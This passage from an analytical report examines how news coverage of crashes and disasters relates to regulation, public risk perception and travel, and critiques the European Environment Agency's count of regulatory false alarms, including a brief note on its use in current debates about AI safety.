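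Coverage can also increase while accidents become rarer. Van der Meer, Kroon and colleagues (2019) collected 9,443 articles about airliner crashes from the four largest Dutch national newspapers between 1991 and 2015. In *Mediatization and the Disproportionate Attention to Negative News* they show that these articles made up a growing share of all articles, while the numbers of crashes and deaths fell. In the 1990s the articles were mostly about technical safety, and later they were more often about victims and political conflict.

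One crash may explain part of this trend. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people, most of them Dutch. Words that the researchers' software grouped under political conflict, such as "rebels" and "tribunal", suggest that much of the later coverage was about this crash. Heavy Dutch reporting of the crash was not disproportionate.

The researchers also found that fewer passengers boarded flights from the Netherlands in months with more crash coverage, but the number of crashes made no detectable difference. However, counting crashes gives equal weight to the crash of a small cargo plane abroad and that of a full airliner from Amsterdam, so the amount of coverage may partly have reflected how serious or how close the crashes were.

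*Do news media kill?* (2022), which used US data from 1996 to 2017, found relatively more road traffic and more fatal road accidents after months with more coverage of plane crashes. Kuran and Sunstein feared this risk trade-off after TWA Flight 800. The order of events supports the idea that coverage moves people from planes to cars, but the study did not use the news-day method, and a terrible crash can put people off flying however newspapers report it. The period also includes the attacks of September 2001, which gave people other reasons to avoid planes.

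Other evidence suggests that the news affects people's sense of risk less than researchers long assumed. Medical Xpress' *Risk perception influenced less by media than previously thought* (2024) describes research at the Technical University of Munich that found deaths among people's own acquaintances mattered more. If so, coverage may influence policy mainly through politicians. Eisensee and Strömberg could not determine why news led to aid, but two of their suggestions do not depend on public fear. Officials may want credit for helping, or they may take a news report as a sign that voters care.

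### Are false alarms common?

Critics of precautionary regulation argue that it produces many unnecessary rules. The European Environment Agency examined this claim in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume collection of case studies. For a chapter of the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false alarm.

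The researchers counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the risk did not exist. They relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on those by national bodies, then on journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 29 | Acid rain, Love Canal |
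| The evidence is still unsettled | 31 | Mobile phones, silicone breast implants |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, Three Mile Island |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Alar, nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, corn blight |

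None of the four confirmed cases began with sensational coverage of an accident. The most harmful, the swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, began with experts. A new strain of flu had infected soldiers in New Jersey and fitted several theories about when the next epidemic was due. Officials tried to prevent gloomy reporting. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government stopped the campaign over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then it had reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

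Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their evidence does not support this, mainly because of how they chose the cases. They used a list of alleged false alarms, most of them from four works, instead of a sample of regulations. The share they judged to be real, four out of 88, therefore measures how often these critics were right, not how often regulators overreact. The list includes global warming and the ozone layer, on which the critics were badly wrong, and it omits any needless rule that nobody complained about in print. The comparison with missed warnings has a similar flaw, because the agency's first volume contained only missed warnings. Its editors had invited industry to submit false alarms but received no suitable ones.

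The verdicts are also open to dispute. An earlier version of the analysis appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that it labelled very uncertain risks as real. He argued that it treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts and unclear statistical associations as proof of cause. Love Canal is a good test of this objection because it is listed among the real risks, although Kuran and Sunstein report that follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends there.

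If all 31 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 35, or 40 percent of the list. Of the 33 cases that Hansen and Tickner judged either real or false, 12 percent were false. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are still confident that false alarms are few.

Their definition also excludes the most common complaint about sensational coverage, that it makes a small risk look large. They treat a hazard as either present or absent, so a regulation based on a hundredfold overestimate of a real danger is not a false alarm. A panic that empties supermarket shelves before regulators act is not one either, and the apple growers' losses over Alar do not count.

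People now cite the agency's work in arguments about AI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AI safety was an engineering problem for the companies building AI, and that alarm about it was doing harm. *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI* (Maynard, 2026), a set of analyses prepared largely by an AI model, compares this view with the agency's case histories. Those histories can show how people missed or misread past warnings, but the count of four false alarms can't be used to estimate how likely a new warning is to be wrong.

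### The missing comparison

These studies measure aid, trade barriers, votes and travel, not whether rules passed after heavy coverage are worse than other rules. Kahn raised that question in 2007 and left it open. He wrote that public anger might produce wasteful laws, or might help ordinary people overcome organised interests that had blocked good ones.

The news-day method could in principle answer this question. Researchers would match accidents that did similar harm on busy and quiet news days, see which ones led to rules, and compare what the rules cost with the deaths they prevented. They would also need to check whether each rule addressed the cause that investigators eventually found.

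Comparing accidents on quiet news days with those on busy ones works only for borderline accidents. The Titanic and Three Mile Island would have led the news on almost any day, so the method cannot show whether coverage shaped the rules that followed them. Accidents that change policy are also rare, as the short list that Lagos and colleagues drew up for American aviation suggests.

Researchers would then need reliable evaluations of the rules themselves, and these can conflict. For example, the two federal evaluations of Standard 301, the fuel safety rule for cars, reached conflicting conclusions.
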